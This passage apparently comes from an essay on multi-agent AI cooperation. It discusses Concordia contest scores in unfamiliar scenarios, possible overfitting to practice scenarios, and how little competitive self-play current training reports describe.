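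The contest does show how hard it is to cooperate in unfamiliar situations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.426 in scenarios the teams had not seen, and only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, for negotiation or for discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so some agents may have been overfitted to them. The difficulty of cooperating in new situations would also complicate a test of whether competitiveness transfers, because a model that fails to cooperate may be incompetent rather than rivalrous.

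Concordia also varied who was in the majority. In some scenarios, copies of the agent under test made up most of the group, with a few strangers, and in others the agent was in the minority. A transfer test could use both arrangements, because a model trained by self-play could look cooperative among its copies and behave quite differently as the only newcomer.

Developers' publications give only a partial idea of how much self-play their training includes. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes reinforcement learning mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where the model has no opponent. Piche and colleagues write more generally that today's agents are trained "from a *single-agent* perspective", with other agents treated as part of a fixed environment. If that is right, competitive self-play has probably contributed little to the differences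 Affonso measured, and the behaviour of current models would be a poor guide to what would happen if developers adopted such training on a large scale.
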